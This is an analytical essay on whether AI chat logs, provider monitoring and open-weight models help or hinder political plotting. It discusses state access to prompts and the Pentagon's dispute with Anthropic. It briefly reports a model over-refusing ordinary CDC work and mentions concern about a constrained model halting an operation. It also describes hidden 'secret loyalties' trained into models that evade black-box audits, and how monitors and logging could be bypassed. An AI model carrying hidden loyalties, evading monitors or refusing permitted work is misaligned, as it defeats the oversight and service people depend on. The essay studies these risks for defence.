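Russia has gone further than most countries in punishing people for what they look up online. Since September 2025, deliberately searching for material on the state's list of extremist content has been an offence with a fine of up to 5,000 roubles. If courts treat a question to a chatbot as a search, the record of that question could be enough evidence for a fine, even if the user published nothing.

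Russians also use DeepSeek, which sends their prompts to China. The FSB would have to ask the Chinese government for them, and that government, though friendly, would learn which Russians the FSB was worried about.

### Whether state access protects rulers from plots

State access arguably favours rulers, because a president's security service can demand his opponents' chats without persuading an independent judge, a power his opponents lack. A single careless message from any plotter can be enough for the service to discover the plot.

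One objection is that people who know about the surveillance will keep quiet. Research from freer countries supports this. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that traffic to terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell by nearly 30% after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in June 2013. Those readers had little to fear, since reading an encyclopedia is legal. A Chinese official has far more to lose, so she is more likely to keep her question about the general secretary to herself.

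A lack of political prompts may partly reflect a lack of interest in politics, not only fear. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free tools to bypass internet censorship, and nearly half never used them. Many of those who did showed no interest in foreign news. A ruler who takes the lack of political prompts as a sign of either loyalty or fear could therefore be wrong.

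When users censor themselves, the records become less useful as intelligence. Serious plotters avoid the service, and the remaining prompts come from the curious, the careless and people who don't realise that their question is sensitive. The economist Timur Kuran calls hiding one's real views in public "preference falsification", and argues that it can leave a regime unaware of how many people want it gone until they suddenly protest in the streets. Chatbot records could have given a ruler an unusually accurate picture of public opinion, but only if people trusted the chatbot.

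But a ruler does not need to catch plotters if he can stop them from organising. Conspirators who are afraid to use a chatbot must draft their own decrees, translate their own messages and plan without its advice. If they also avoid phones and messaging apps, they will find it hard to recruit anyone they don't already know. So known surveillance may still prevent plots, even though it is a poor way to discover them.

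The advantage is also much smaller against people inside the government. A member of the ruler's staff can say that a question about emergency powers or troop movements was for work. Senior security officials may control the searches themselves. Sun Lijun, a Chinese vice-minister of public security, received a suspended death sentence in 2022 for corruption and other crimes, and the party accused him of building a faction to control key departments. Nobody charged him with planning a coup, but an official in his position could have found out whether investigators were looking into his friends, and might have been able to read his rivals' chats.

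Access to records also cannot stop people who have enough soldiers. The FSB had sweeping powers over Russian phone and internet traffic in June 2023, when Yevgeny Prigozhin sent his Wagner mercenaries towards Moscow. He had publicly insulted the defence minister for months, so the authorities had little need to read private messages to know that he was dangerous. His men still took over a military headquarters in Rostov and drove most of the way to the capital before he called them back.

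## What providers can see when the user is a government

An officeholder who plans to keep power unlawfully may not need a personal ChatGPT account, because his government probably already pays for AI. If he uses that service, what the provider can see depends on the contract and on whose computers run the model.

Suppose an interior minister expects to lose an election and wants to postpone it. His aides ask an AI model to draft an emergency decree, predict which judges would strike it down, and match protest organisers to home addresses. Contracts differ, but the table shows who could usually read those prompts.

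| Where the model runs | Who holds the logs | Who may read them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business account | The AI company, with copies in the ministry's workspace | The ministry's administrators, and the AI company's reviewers if software flags something |
| Government cloud | The ministry and the cloud company | The ministry, and cloud staff if the contract allows it; often not the AI company |
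| Classified network | The ministry and its contractors | People with security clearance, who may include some of the AI company's staff |
| The state's own machines | The state | Whoever the state chooses |

### Four official arrangements

When a minister's aides use an ordinary business account, the provider's classifiers screen their activity much as they would any other customer's. Anthropic caught Chinese and Iranian officials on ordinary accounts.

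The same safeguards can obstruct officials doing their jobs. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the CDC, the US public-health agency, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. Fixing this was reasonable for a health agency, but an interior ministry could make the same complaint about justified refusals.

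A government cloud is a group of data centres that a cloud company reserves for official customers and runs under stricter security rules. A ministry using one gets the AI model through the cloud company, so the AI company may never receive the prompts. But the minister doesn't employ the cloud company's engineers, and a prosecutor could serve a warrant on the cloud company for any logs it keeps.

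A classified network is separate from the public internet, and only people with security clearance can use it. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes for national-security users. According to Lin, a monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. A request to find protest organisers could therefore get a very high score without anyone outside the government learning of it. Under secrecy law, an official who showed the prompt to a journalist could go to prison.

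If a state runs a model on its own machines, the state controls the logs and can choose not to keep any. The developer may know little more than the customer's name. The technicians who maintain the machines could notice signs of a plot, but a minister who is plotting can choose technicians he trusts.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

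The surveillance ban matters more for political plotting, because a leader who wants to stay in power has to know who might resist. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. If he is right, a promise to obey the law offers limited protection.

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept the Pentagon's terms, and the company refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier on security grounds.

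### What each side said about control and visibility

The Pentagon argued that Anthropic would have too much control. Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote in a memo that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He later added that, in a December meeting, Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the company's bans.

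Anthropic told an appeals court in April that it had no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Lin found that the government had not rebutted this evidence and had backed away from its claim about backdoor access. She described Anthropic's usage policy as "a purely contractual limit". The company could not enforce it with software or see directly whether officials obeyed it.

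Anthropic's lack of access to the Pentagon's prompts helped its case, because a company that could read them would have looked more like the danger Michael described. But if officials had used Claude to track the president's opponents, Anthropic could probably have learned of it only from a whistleblower or the press.

Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports in the court record linked the episode to Palantir and the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection to the use, but Michael still cited the question as evidence of hostility. A supplier that can't read the logs and gets into trouble for asking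 questions has few ways to find out whether a customer is keeping its promises.

Anthropic still has some influence through training because, as the appeals court pointed out, it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it makes a new version. A model trained to refuse might decline to help the interior minister's aides even on a network that its developer can't see. The refusal could slow the minister down, but it would not alert anyone to the aides' request.

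### OpenAI's terms for classified use

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes the terms. The models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI controls the safety software, including classifiers, which it can update. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are also involved.

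OpenAI says this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no automated high-stakes decisions such as social-credit scoring. It says other companies relied mainly on usage policies, and Lin's account of Anthropic's contract supports that claim.

OpenAI's arrangement should make misuse easier to detect, but in its announcement OpenAI does not explain whether its staff can read a flagged prompt, how long anyone stores it, or whether cleared employees may tell the company's leaders what they have seen. Outsiders also can't test whether the classifiers work.

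The contract allows "all lawful purposes", subject to limits that mostly refer to existing laws and Pentagon rules. On 2 March OpenAI announced an additional clause against intentional domestic surveillance, including with personal data bought from brokers. A classifier might detect an official matching protesters to addresses, but it would be hard to determine whether the official had a lawful reason. None of OpenAI's three limits clearly covers a decree that unlawfully postpones an election.

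The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. This keeps OpenAI out of some of the riskiest work, but its classifiers can't monitor what those agencies do with other companies' models. OpenAI says it could end the contract if it found a breach. That would stop the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models, but would not by itself alert Congress or the people under surveillance.

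### Where the case stands in December 2026

Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August Lin struck down one of Hegseth's two designations, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing any business with the company.

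On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority read a 2018 procurement law as covering a supplier that restricts its product, even for good reasons. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges took seriously the risk that an overly constrained model could shut down and cause a military operation to fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been concerned with subversion and deception, not with a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

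Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably grant the request. The court appears not to have ruled on it by early December.

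For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain. The decision also gives other suppliers a reason not to ask for the right to inspect how officials use their models, since Hegseth could treat such a request as another attempt to control military operations.

### Forethought's proposals for preventing AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar considered how such records might be used in an April 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation. They observe that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI replaces those people, a small group could seize power with much less help.

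Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* makes several recommendations about information that outsiders could check. It recommends that developers disclose what their models can do, what rules the models follow and how the company uses its computing power, and that they give several independent parties access to advanced capabilities. It also recommends that governments build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and that security inside AI companies be strong enough to withstand the companies' own senior executives.

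Figures on computing power would be most useful for finding large secret projects. A company that spent a month retraining a model to obey its chief executive would use a great deal of computing power, and an inspector could ask what it was for. The interior minister's decree would take a few seconds of computing, too little to notice in the total. To find it, an inspector would need logs of high-stakes uses, such as military planning, surveillance of citizens and changes to a model's training. Each entry would have to record who gave the instruction and what the model did.

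Deciding who should read the logs is harder. If they go only to the ministry's security office, the minister can ask his subordinates what they have found. Sending them to several bodies makes a cover-up more difficult, but each copy is another target for foreign spies. One solution would be to give an inspector the encrypted log and a court the key, so that the inspector would need the court's approval to read individual prompts. A legislative committee could receive regular counts of high-stakes uses and ask why a number had suddenly risen.

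### Who could switch the logs off

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections while seizing power. But it argues that no one acting alone could remove others, such as government oversight and software-enforced terms of service. For example, a provider could set up its cloud so that the model answers only after an outside body has received the log entry.

The Pentagon dispute suggests at least two ways a government could get around a provider's insistence on logging. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production, to make Anthropic provide Claude without its restrictions. He also told the company that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. If only one provider insisted on logging, it could lose the contract.

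A law that required every supplier to keep logs would remove the second option. It would also have to cover models running on the state's own machines, where officials could otherwise disconnect the logging software. A leader ready to cancel an election might ignore such a law, but he would then have to give his engineers a plainly illegal order, and one of them might report it.

The outside body could also treat a loss of contact as a warning, for example if the ministry's system normally sent it a signal every hour and the signals stopped the night before an emergency decree. Networks sometimes fail for ordinary reasons, so the body would need the power to send an inspector the same day. Otherwise the minister could blame a technical fault until it was too late to act.

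### Plotters inside an AI company

Executives and engineers at an AI company may have access to models unavailable to outsiders, including versions without the usual safeguards. The company also keeps the records of that use, so a plotter in senior management might be able to edit the evidence against him.

Forethought considers company leaders the most likely source of "secret loyalties", meaning hidden goals that make a model serve one person. A chief executive might tell AI systems to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models without any human employee needing to know. If the army later adopted those models, the executive could control part of the army without recruiting any officers. This scenario is hypothetical, and no AI executive is publicly known to have attempted it.

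Ordinary security measures work poorly against senior leaders. *AI Integrity* (2026) notes that they can often override security controls and justify unusual access. It cites Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as examples of what can happen when powerful people face little accountability.

Questioning the finished model may not reveal the plot either. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) trained models of three sizes to have secret loyalties, then tested auditing methods that examine a model only from the outside. Auditors did better when they knew whom the model served, but still missed most cases. Monitoring the training data reliably identified the examples that had created the loyalty. An inspector should therefore ask for the training data and a record of who changed it, as well as employees' prompts. This works only if the company can't replace the original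 data before the inspector arrives.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that companies give regulators evidence about their defences against insiders. Most of it would stay confidential, because a malicious employee could exploit the details. That secrecy seems sensible as protection against a rogue engineer, but a chief executive and a president could plot together, so a second copy of the evidence should go to a body that neither of them controls.

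### Whether a company should monitor an elected government

The strongest argument against monitoring by providers is that voters can't remove the chief executive of an AI company the way they can remove a president. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions, which he said did not belong to "unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that armed forces face dangerous uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

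There are also practical objections to letting a company read a government's prompts. The company can learn the government's negotiating positions, military plans and worries about its allies. It might use that knowledge to win its next contract, or a foreign hacker might steal the records. Its staff might also mistake a policy they dislike for a coup.

These objections are persuasive against a company that reads official prompts at will and can stop an operation. They are much weaker against a system that only records what officials do, because a log does not prevent anyone from acting. An elected government is also not entitled to cancel the next election. Courts, legislatures and inspectors' offices are already entitled to check whether it has tried, and they could hold the records instead of the company.

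Each of these institutions has its own weakness:

- Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside US agencies, can have security clearance and technical staff, but they are vulnerable to the president. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's.
- A legislature is independent of the executive on paper, but its majority may support the plotters, so members of the opposition would need access too.
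- Judges are harder to dismiss. The US court that oversees foreign-intelligence surveillance already receives secret reports when agencies break its rules, but it depends heavily on the government to report its own failures.

Governments may also create some of these records in order to monitor the AI models themselves. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), a memo from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, urges agencies to monitor AI models on sensitive networks much as they monitor employees who might leak secrets or commit sabotage. To judge whether a model acted on its own, an investigator would have to see what an official had asked it to do, so the log would cover the official's requests as well as the model's actions.

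An agency's security staff could read that log for everyday purposes, and a copy would go automatically to an inspector whom the head of the agency can't dismiss. The provider would maintain the software and report any attempt to disable it, but wouldn't read the prompts. A court could open the relevant entries at the request of the inspector or a fixed minority of legislators. The interior minister would then have to corrupt several institutions before the election instead of one office in his own ministry.

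## Open-weight models run on the user's own machines

Anthropic could ban the person building Mali's national surveillance platform, but it could not switch the platform off. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, the capital, who worked with the state intelligence service. The subscriber used Claude in place of an engineering team to build Lakana 360, which monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks.

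The platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise the voice of someone who changes SIM cards, flag people who use encryption or VPNs, infer that people have met in secret, and match them against the national biometric register. An officer can also enter any phone number and have an AI model write an intelligence dossier on it.

Malian law requires a court order for some of these records. The warrant check was removed from the component that writes the dossiers, and Anthropic concluded that the consultant intended to evade the law. Army officers took power in Mali in 2020, and the government dissolved all political parties in May 2025. A secret system that finds opponents' meetings without a court order comes close to political plotting, because it uses unlawful means that could help keep the rulers in power. But Anthropic does not show that any minister ordered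 the change, and a country fighting jihadist insurgents also has legitimate reasons to monitor phones.

The models that write the dossiers run on the intelligence service's own machines, so although Anthropic saw the platform's design, it would not have seen which phone numbers officers looked up afterwards. Its ban ended Claude's help with the design, but the installed system kept working. A ban before installation might have left the service with unfinished software.

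### Hosted for one stage, local for another

Mali's intelligence service could run the platform without Anthropic because some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. No outside provider receives the prompts when someone runs such a model on their own machines (local use).

The Chinese police user also mentioned local use, saying that provincial teams had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and YOLOv8, which finds objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. The anti-Takaichi posts it examined did not appear to come from its own models, which is consistent with the claim, but the operators could also have used another company's service.

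Anthropic found a similar division of labour in a military case. A Chinese defence researcher used Claude to build software for jamming radars and suppressing air defences, and partway through the work changed the software's default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The researcher also ran a model on an internal network and connected the software to it.

| User | What the hosted service revealed | What local use could hide |
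|---|---|---|
| Malian consultant | The platform's design and the missing warrant check | Whom officers investigated |
| Chinese police user | Plans, staffing and results | Drafts of posts and profiles of targets, if the claim is true |
| Chinese defence researcher | The software's design and the targets in Taiwan | Later questions to the internal model |

In the first and third cases, the user used the hosted service for difficult engineering. The police user used it for editing, which a local model could have done, so convenience or habit probably mattered more than the model's ability. Design documents and status reports are good evidence of a project's purpose, but warning the victims requires their names, which are more likely to be in the part of the work done on the user's own machine.

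These cases can't show how often plotters mix the two, since a group that did everything locally would not appear in the companies' reports. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, says that more skilled hackers may choose open models to avoid being monitored.

### What a model needs from a computer

An open-weight model is essentially a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. The user downloads it, and a program loads the numbers into the computer's memory. When the user types a prompt, the computer uses the numbers to calculate the answer one word fragment at a time. After the download, none of this requires an internet connection.

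The company that made the model receives neither the prompt nor the answer, so it cannot score them with a classifier, ban the user or give the police a copy. The computer may still keep a history, but the computer's owner controls it.

Memory is the main practical obstacle. The space that a model's parameters take up is:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. Developers often publish models at 16 bits per parameter. Users can round the parameters to 4 bits each, which shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size and usually makes the model slightly less accurate.

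| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Memory at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical small model | 30 billion | 15 GB | 60 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 336 GB | 1.3 TB |
| A typical large model | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 2 TB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | 5.6 TB |

The figure for Kimi K3 is based on the parameter count in the paper *Kimi K3*, by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of the same model.

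Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters, so by the formula it should need 550 GB at 4 bits and 2.2 TB at 16 bits. TrustList's *Ergo launch* gives the actual file sizes as 626 GB and 2.22 TB. The 4-bit file is probably larger than predicted because the format stores extra scaling numbers and keeps some parts of the model at higher precision.

The computer also needs working memory for the conversation, and longer conversations need more. Eight data-centre processors with 80 GB each could hold Ergo's 4-bit file with only 14 GB to spare. Ergo uses just 55 billion of its parameters for each word fragment, which makes it faster but saves no memory, since the next fragment may need different parameters.

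A 30-billion-parameter model fits on a good gaming graphics card or a well-equipped laptop, which an army officer could buy. A trillion-parameter model needs a server that costs far more and someone who can maintain it. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Ergo is optimised for Amazon's own chips, and that it was unclear how easily customers could run it themselves at first. The largest open models are thus most practical for governments and companies, which makes them more useful to plotters already in office than to those outside it.

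### How far open models trail closed ones

Plotters who use only local models give up some capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026, it found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The average gap in scores was eight points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

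The size of the gap depends on the skill and the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for hacking and related skills in October 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or accidentally train it on the questions, so the longer estimate may be a better guide to the lag on new tasks.

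Kimi K3.1 Pro briefly made the gap between open-weight and closed models look very small. When Moonshot launched it on 23 October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By 4 December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the firm's index (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). Stronger closed models had come out in between, and the two comparisons may use different versions of the index.

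Amazon (2026) published a comparison of models when it released Ergo. The table shows percentages or benchmark scores, and higher is better. Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro and French company Mistral's Large 4 are open-weight models. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 are Anthropic's closed models.

| Kind of work | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Mistral Large 4 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tasks (GDPval-AA) | 89.0 | 86.2 | 86.7 | 90.8 | 84.4 |
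| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 59.1 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| Scientific computing (Terminal-Bench Science) | 35.7 | 21.3 | 3.1 | 61.2 | 70.2 |
| Very long software tasks (Amazon's own test) | 13.1 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 60.1 | 72.6 |

Amazon ran these tests itself and wanted to promote Ergo, so the most believable results are in the bottom row, where Ergo loses badly to both of Anthropic's models. On professional tasks the open models are about as good as the closed ones, but on the longest software tasks the best closed model scores more than three times as high as the best open one.

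Someone with an ordinary computer has to use a much smaller model, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best AI from no more than a year earlier. For example, in February 2026 Alibaba's hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 145 by Epoch's measure, compared with 143 for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's largest model in May 2025. The margins of error overlap, and a copy compressed to 4 bits per parameter might do slightly worse, but that copy would need only 17.5 GB.

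### Which tasks in a plot need a frontier model

The interior minister's aides from the previous section wanted an emergency decree, a forecast of which judges would strike it down, and the home addresses of protest organisers. None of this clearly requires a frontier model (one of the most capable available). Ministries already have address databases and lawyers who write decrees. A small model could polish the decree's wording or translate a statement for foreign embassies. A stronger model might predict the judges' rulings a little better, though the aides couldn't tell until the court ruled.

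Local models are also well suited to sorting large amounts of text. The Iranian unit that had Claude pick out opposition accounts from tweets needed the same simple judgement made many times. A local model could have made most of those judgements at little cost beyond hardware and electricity, though it would have made more mistakes, including wrongly labelling people as opponents.

Writing a message is harder when it has to deceive a particular person. The Chinese user who tried to recruit informants in Syria relied on Claude to write convincing Syrian dialect. A small model trained mainly on English and Chinese might produce stiff Arabic that gave the sender away. Plotters writing to colleagues in their own language don't face that risk.

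The best closed models still have a large advantage in building complicated software. Lakana 360 had to connect three mobile networks, several state registers and a voice-recognition system, and the consultant apparently had no engineering team. Claude did the difficult engineering and local models wrote the dossiers, roughly as one would expect from the benchmark results.

This advantage may not expose the next such consultant. In Amazon's tests, Ergo outscored Claude Opus 4.8, from Anthropic's previous generation, by 65.4 to 40.8 on software engineering and by 20.5 to 5.7 on very long tasks. Anthropic disrupted its surveillance cases between January and July 2026, so the Malian consultant probably used a Claude model from about that generation or earlier. Someone with a suitable server could start the same project in December with a downloaded model that was probably at least as good.

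An intelligence service that can monitor 25 million SIM cards can presumably afford the hardware to run a large open-weight model for national surveillance. A handful of junior officers plotting against it probably can't, but they also have less need for a large model. A model that runs on a laptop was probably good enough well before 2026 for the speeches, schedules and translations a small conspiracy might want.

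### Whether plotters can escape entirely

Plotters who download a model and run it on their own computers keep their prompts out of AI companies' records. But people say they "use an open model" in several situations, and in some of them another company receives everything they type.

| Where the open model runs | Who can normally read the prompts | Who else may know something |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own computer | The user, and anyone with access to the computer | The seller of the hardware and the website that supplied the model |
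| An organisation's own server | The organisation's administrators | Suppliers, contractors and colleagues |
| A rented server | The customer; the cloud company may be able to copy the disk | The cloud company, which has payment and connection records |
| Another company's hosted service | That company, as its policies allow | Payment firms and business partners |

Rented servers fall between local and hosted use. The customer installs the model and controls its settings, but a cloud company owns the machine. The company normally has no reason to look at the customer's prompts, but investigators with a warrant can ask it for account records and stored files. Some users combine rented servers with hosted AI. In one of Anthropic's cases, a group of Russian freelancers used Claude to write software for attack drones and also rented a machine with graphics processors to train their own model.

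When someone uses an open model through a hosted service, their prompts still go to a provider. Willison tried Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's service before the weights were available, so his prompts went to a Chinese AI company. Amazon serves Ergo on Bedrock with zero data retention, according to TrustList. A customer can also download the same model and run it without Amazon. An investigator therefore can't tell from the model's name alone whether a provider ever had the prompts.

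This confusion could also mislead plotters. An officer who has read that Kimi is "open" might use Moonshot's app and assume that nobody else can see the chat. But Moonshot would hold the chat, just as OpenAI holds chats with ChatGPT, and Chinese rules on state access would apply.

### Hosted services that their operators cannot read

Some companies have built hosted services meant to keep prompts secret even from their own staff. In 2024, Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal, later launched a chatbot called Confer with a similar aim.

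These services rely on a locked area inside the server's hardware. Before sending a prompt, the user's device requests a signed statement identifying the software running there. The device compares that software with a version that outside researchers can inspect. If the two match, it encrypts the prompt so that it can be decrypted only inside the locked area. The model generates its reply there, and the software encrypts the reply and keeps no readable copy of the conversation on the server.

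Zero data retention is a weaker protection because the provider still handles readable prompts as they arrive. An employee could secretly copy them, or a court could order the provider to keep them. In a locked service, the provider should have nothing readable to copy.

A warrant served on such a company might produce a name, a payment record and connection times. Those records could still help, as they would have in Seoul, where the dispute was over when the bodyguard asked the questions. But the company could not publish a report like OpenAI's on the Chinese police user, because its investigators would not have seen the documents.

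The protection depends on the hardware and on the company's honesty about its software. In October 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from several such chips with equipment costing less than $1,000. A government might also order a company to weaken the design. In early 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, and Apple responded by withdrawing that protection from British users. To weaken a locked AI service, a company would have to change the software on its servers, and outside researchers might notice the change.

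The company could run a classifier inside the locked area and have it refuse dangerous requests without telling anyone. If the classifier also alerted staff, the company could catch some plotters, but it would break its promise of secrecy, which journalists and dissidents also need.

### What other investigators may still find

When plotters run a model on their own machines, police and intelligence agencies can still use most of the methods they used to investigate coups before chatbots existed. A seized computer may hold the model, its chat history and the documents written with it, but investigators usually need to identify a suspect before they can seize one.

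Purchase and network records can support a case, especially one against an organisation. Buying a server for a trillion-parameter model involves a supplier, an invoice and often an import licence. Downloading a model creates traffic on a network, and the website that hosts the model may record the user's account or IP address. Neither the purchase nor the download is suspicious by itself, since many businesses run open models for privacy. A list of everyone who had downloaded Qwen would therefore be even less useful for finding plotters than a list of everyone who had asked about martial law.

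Informants are more likely to reveal what a group intends. A coup needs soldiers, drivers and officials, and each recruit may refuse or tell someone. Using a model to draft a decree can reduce the number of assistants who see it, but someone still has to announce it. Forethought's concern about AI replacing soldiers and civil servants is more serious here than the loss of chat logs, because replacing them would leave fewer people who could warn anyone.

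State surveillance systems also create their own records. Anthropic found that the Malian dossier component was set to keep data indefinitely. If its logs show which officer asked about which phone number, a later government or court could learn whom the service had targeted. When East Germany's regime collapsed, citizens occupied the offices of the Stasi, its secret police, to stop staff from destroying the files. People could similarly save a local AI system's records, though probably too late to help many of those whose data it holds.

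Finally, a plot has to affect the outside world. OpenAI began its inquiry into the Burke Institute with published social media posts, not with a prompt, and outside researchers can start the same way with posts written using a local model. They would be less likely to discover who ordered the campaign, because OpenAI identified much of that network from what its members asked ChatGPT to do.

### Proposals to restrict open weights

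Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall the copies or ban the people who have them. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. Critics therefore want developers or governments to stop the release of models with dangerous abilities. They mostly cite hacking and biological weapons, and rarely political plotting.

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the best open model it tested, the Chinese GLM-5.2, trailed the best closed models at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for earlier open models. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, but probably the best open model for hacking when it came out. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into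 working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

Critics and supporters of open-weight models draw different conclusions from such results. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of the research group SaferAI says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital cannot. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, replies that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach.

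A less drastic option is to remove dangerous knowledge before release. Moonshot cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. This may work for a specialised skill, but it would do little against political plotting, which draws on law, history and persuasive writing. Removing everything useful to a plotter would also remove material that a history teacher needs.

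Governments have been reluctant to ban open-weight models. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency recommended monitoring their risks and being ready to act, rather than restricting them immediately. The Next Web reports that a newer White House framework provides for reviewing some closed models for hacking risk but apparently leaves out open ones. Exempting open models makes little sense if the aim is to catch dangerous abilities before release, since a provider can add safeguards to a hosted model later but can't update copies that other people have downloaded.

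Restrictions would also have drawbacks. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that open models let users adapt them and collaborate more easily. Open models also protect people from the governments described in earlier sections. The Chinese official with a question about replacing the general secretary could ask a model on her own computer, and the police could not get the chat from a provider.

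Supporters of restrictions can answer that the same privacy protects the Malian intelligence service, which has far more power to hurt people than one official with a laptop. They are right about the harm, but a ban on new releases would not remove the models the service already runs, and a developer in another country might supply the next one. Mali's courts could do more by enforcing the warrant requirement, if they were independent enough to do so. Foreign governments could also restrict sales of the interception equipment the platform depends on.

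Secret political planning is a weak reason to restrict open weights in general. Small models that people have already downloaded can do the tasks most plots need, while a restriction would take private access away from everyone. The case is stronger for restricting a model that would give a small group a new ability to hack a parliament or an election authority, because the danger then comes from the model's capabilities as well as from the lack of monitoring by a provider.

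For such models, developers could offer the hosted version first and publish the weights only after outside testing. Moonshot did something like this on a small scale, opening its hosted service on 23 October and publishing the weights by 5 November, when TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) appeared. Thirteen days is too short for most investigations of the kind OpenAI and Anthropic describe. A six-month delay would give testers and software companies more time to find and fix weaknesses. It would also keep anyone who needed the newest model on a monitored service for longer, although a patient government could wait for the weights.
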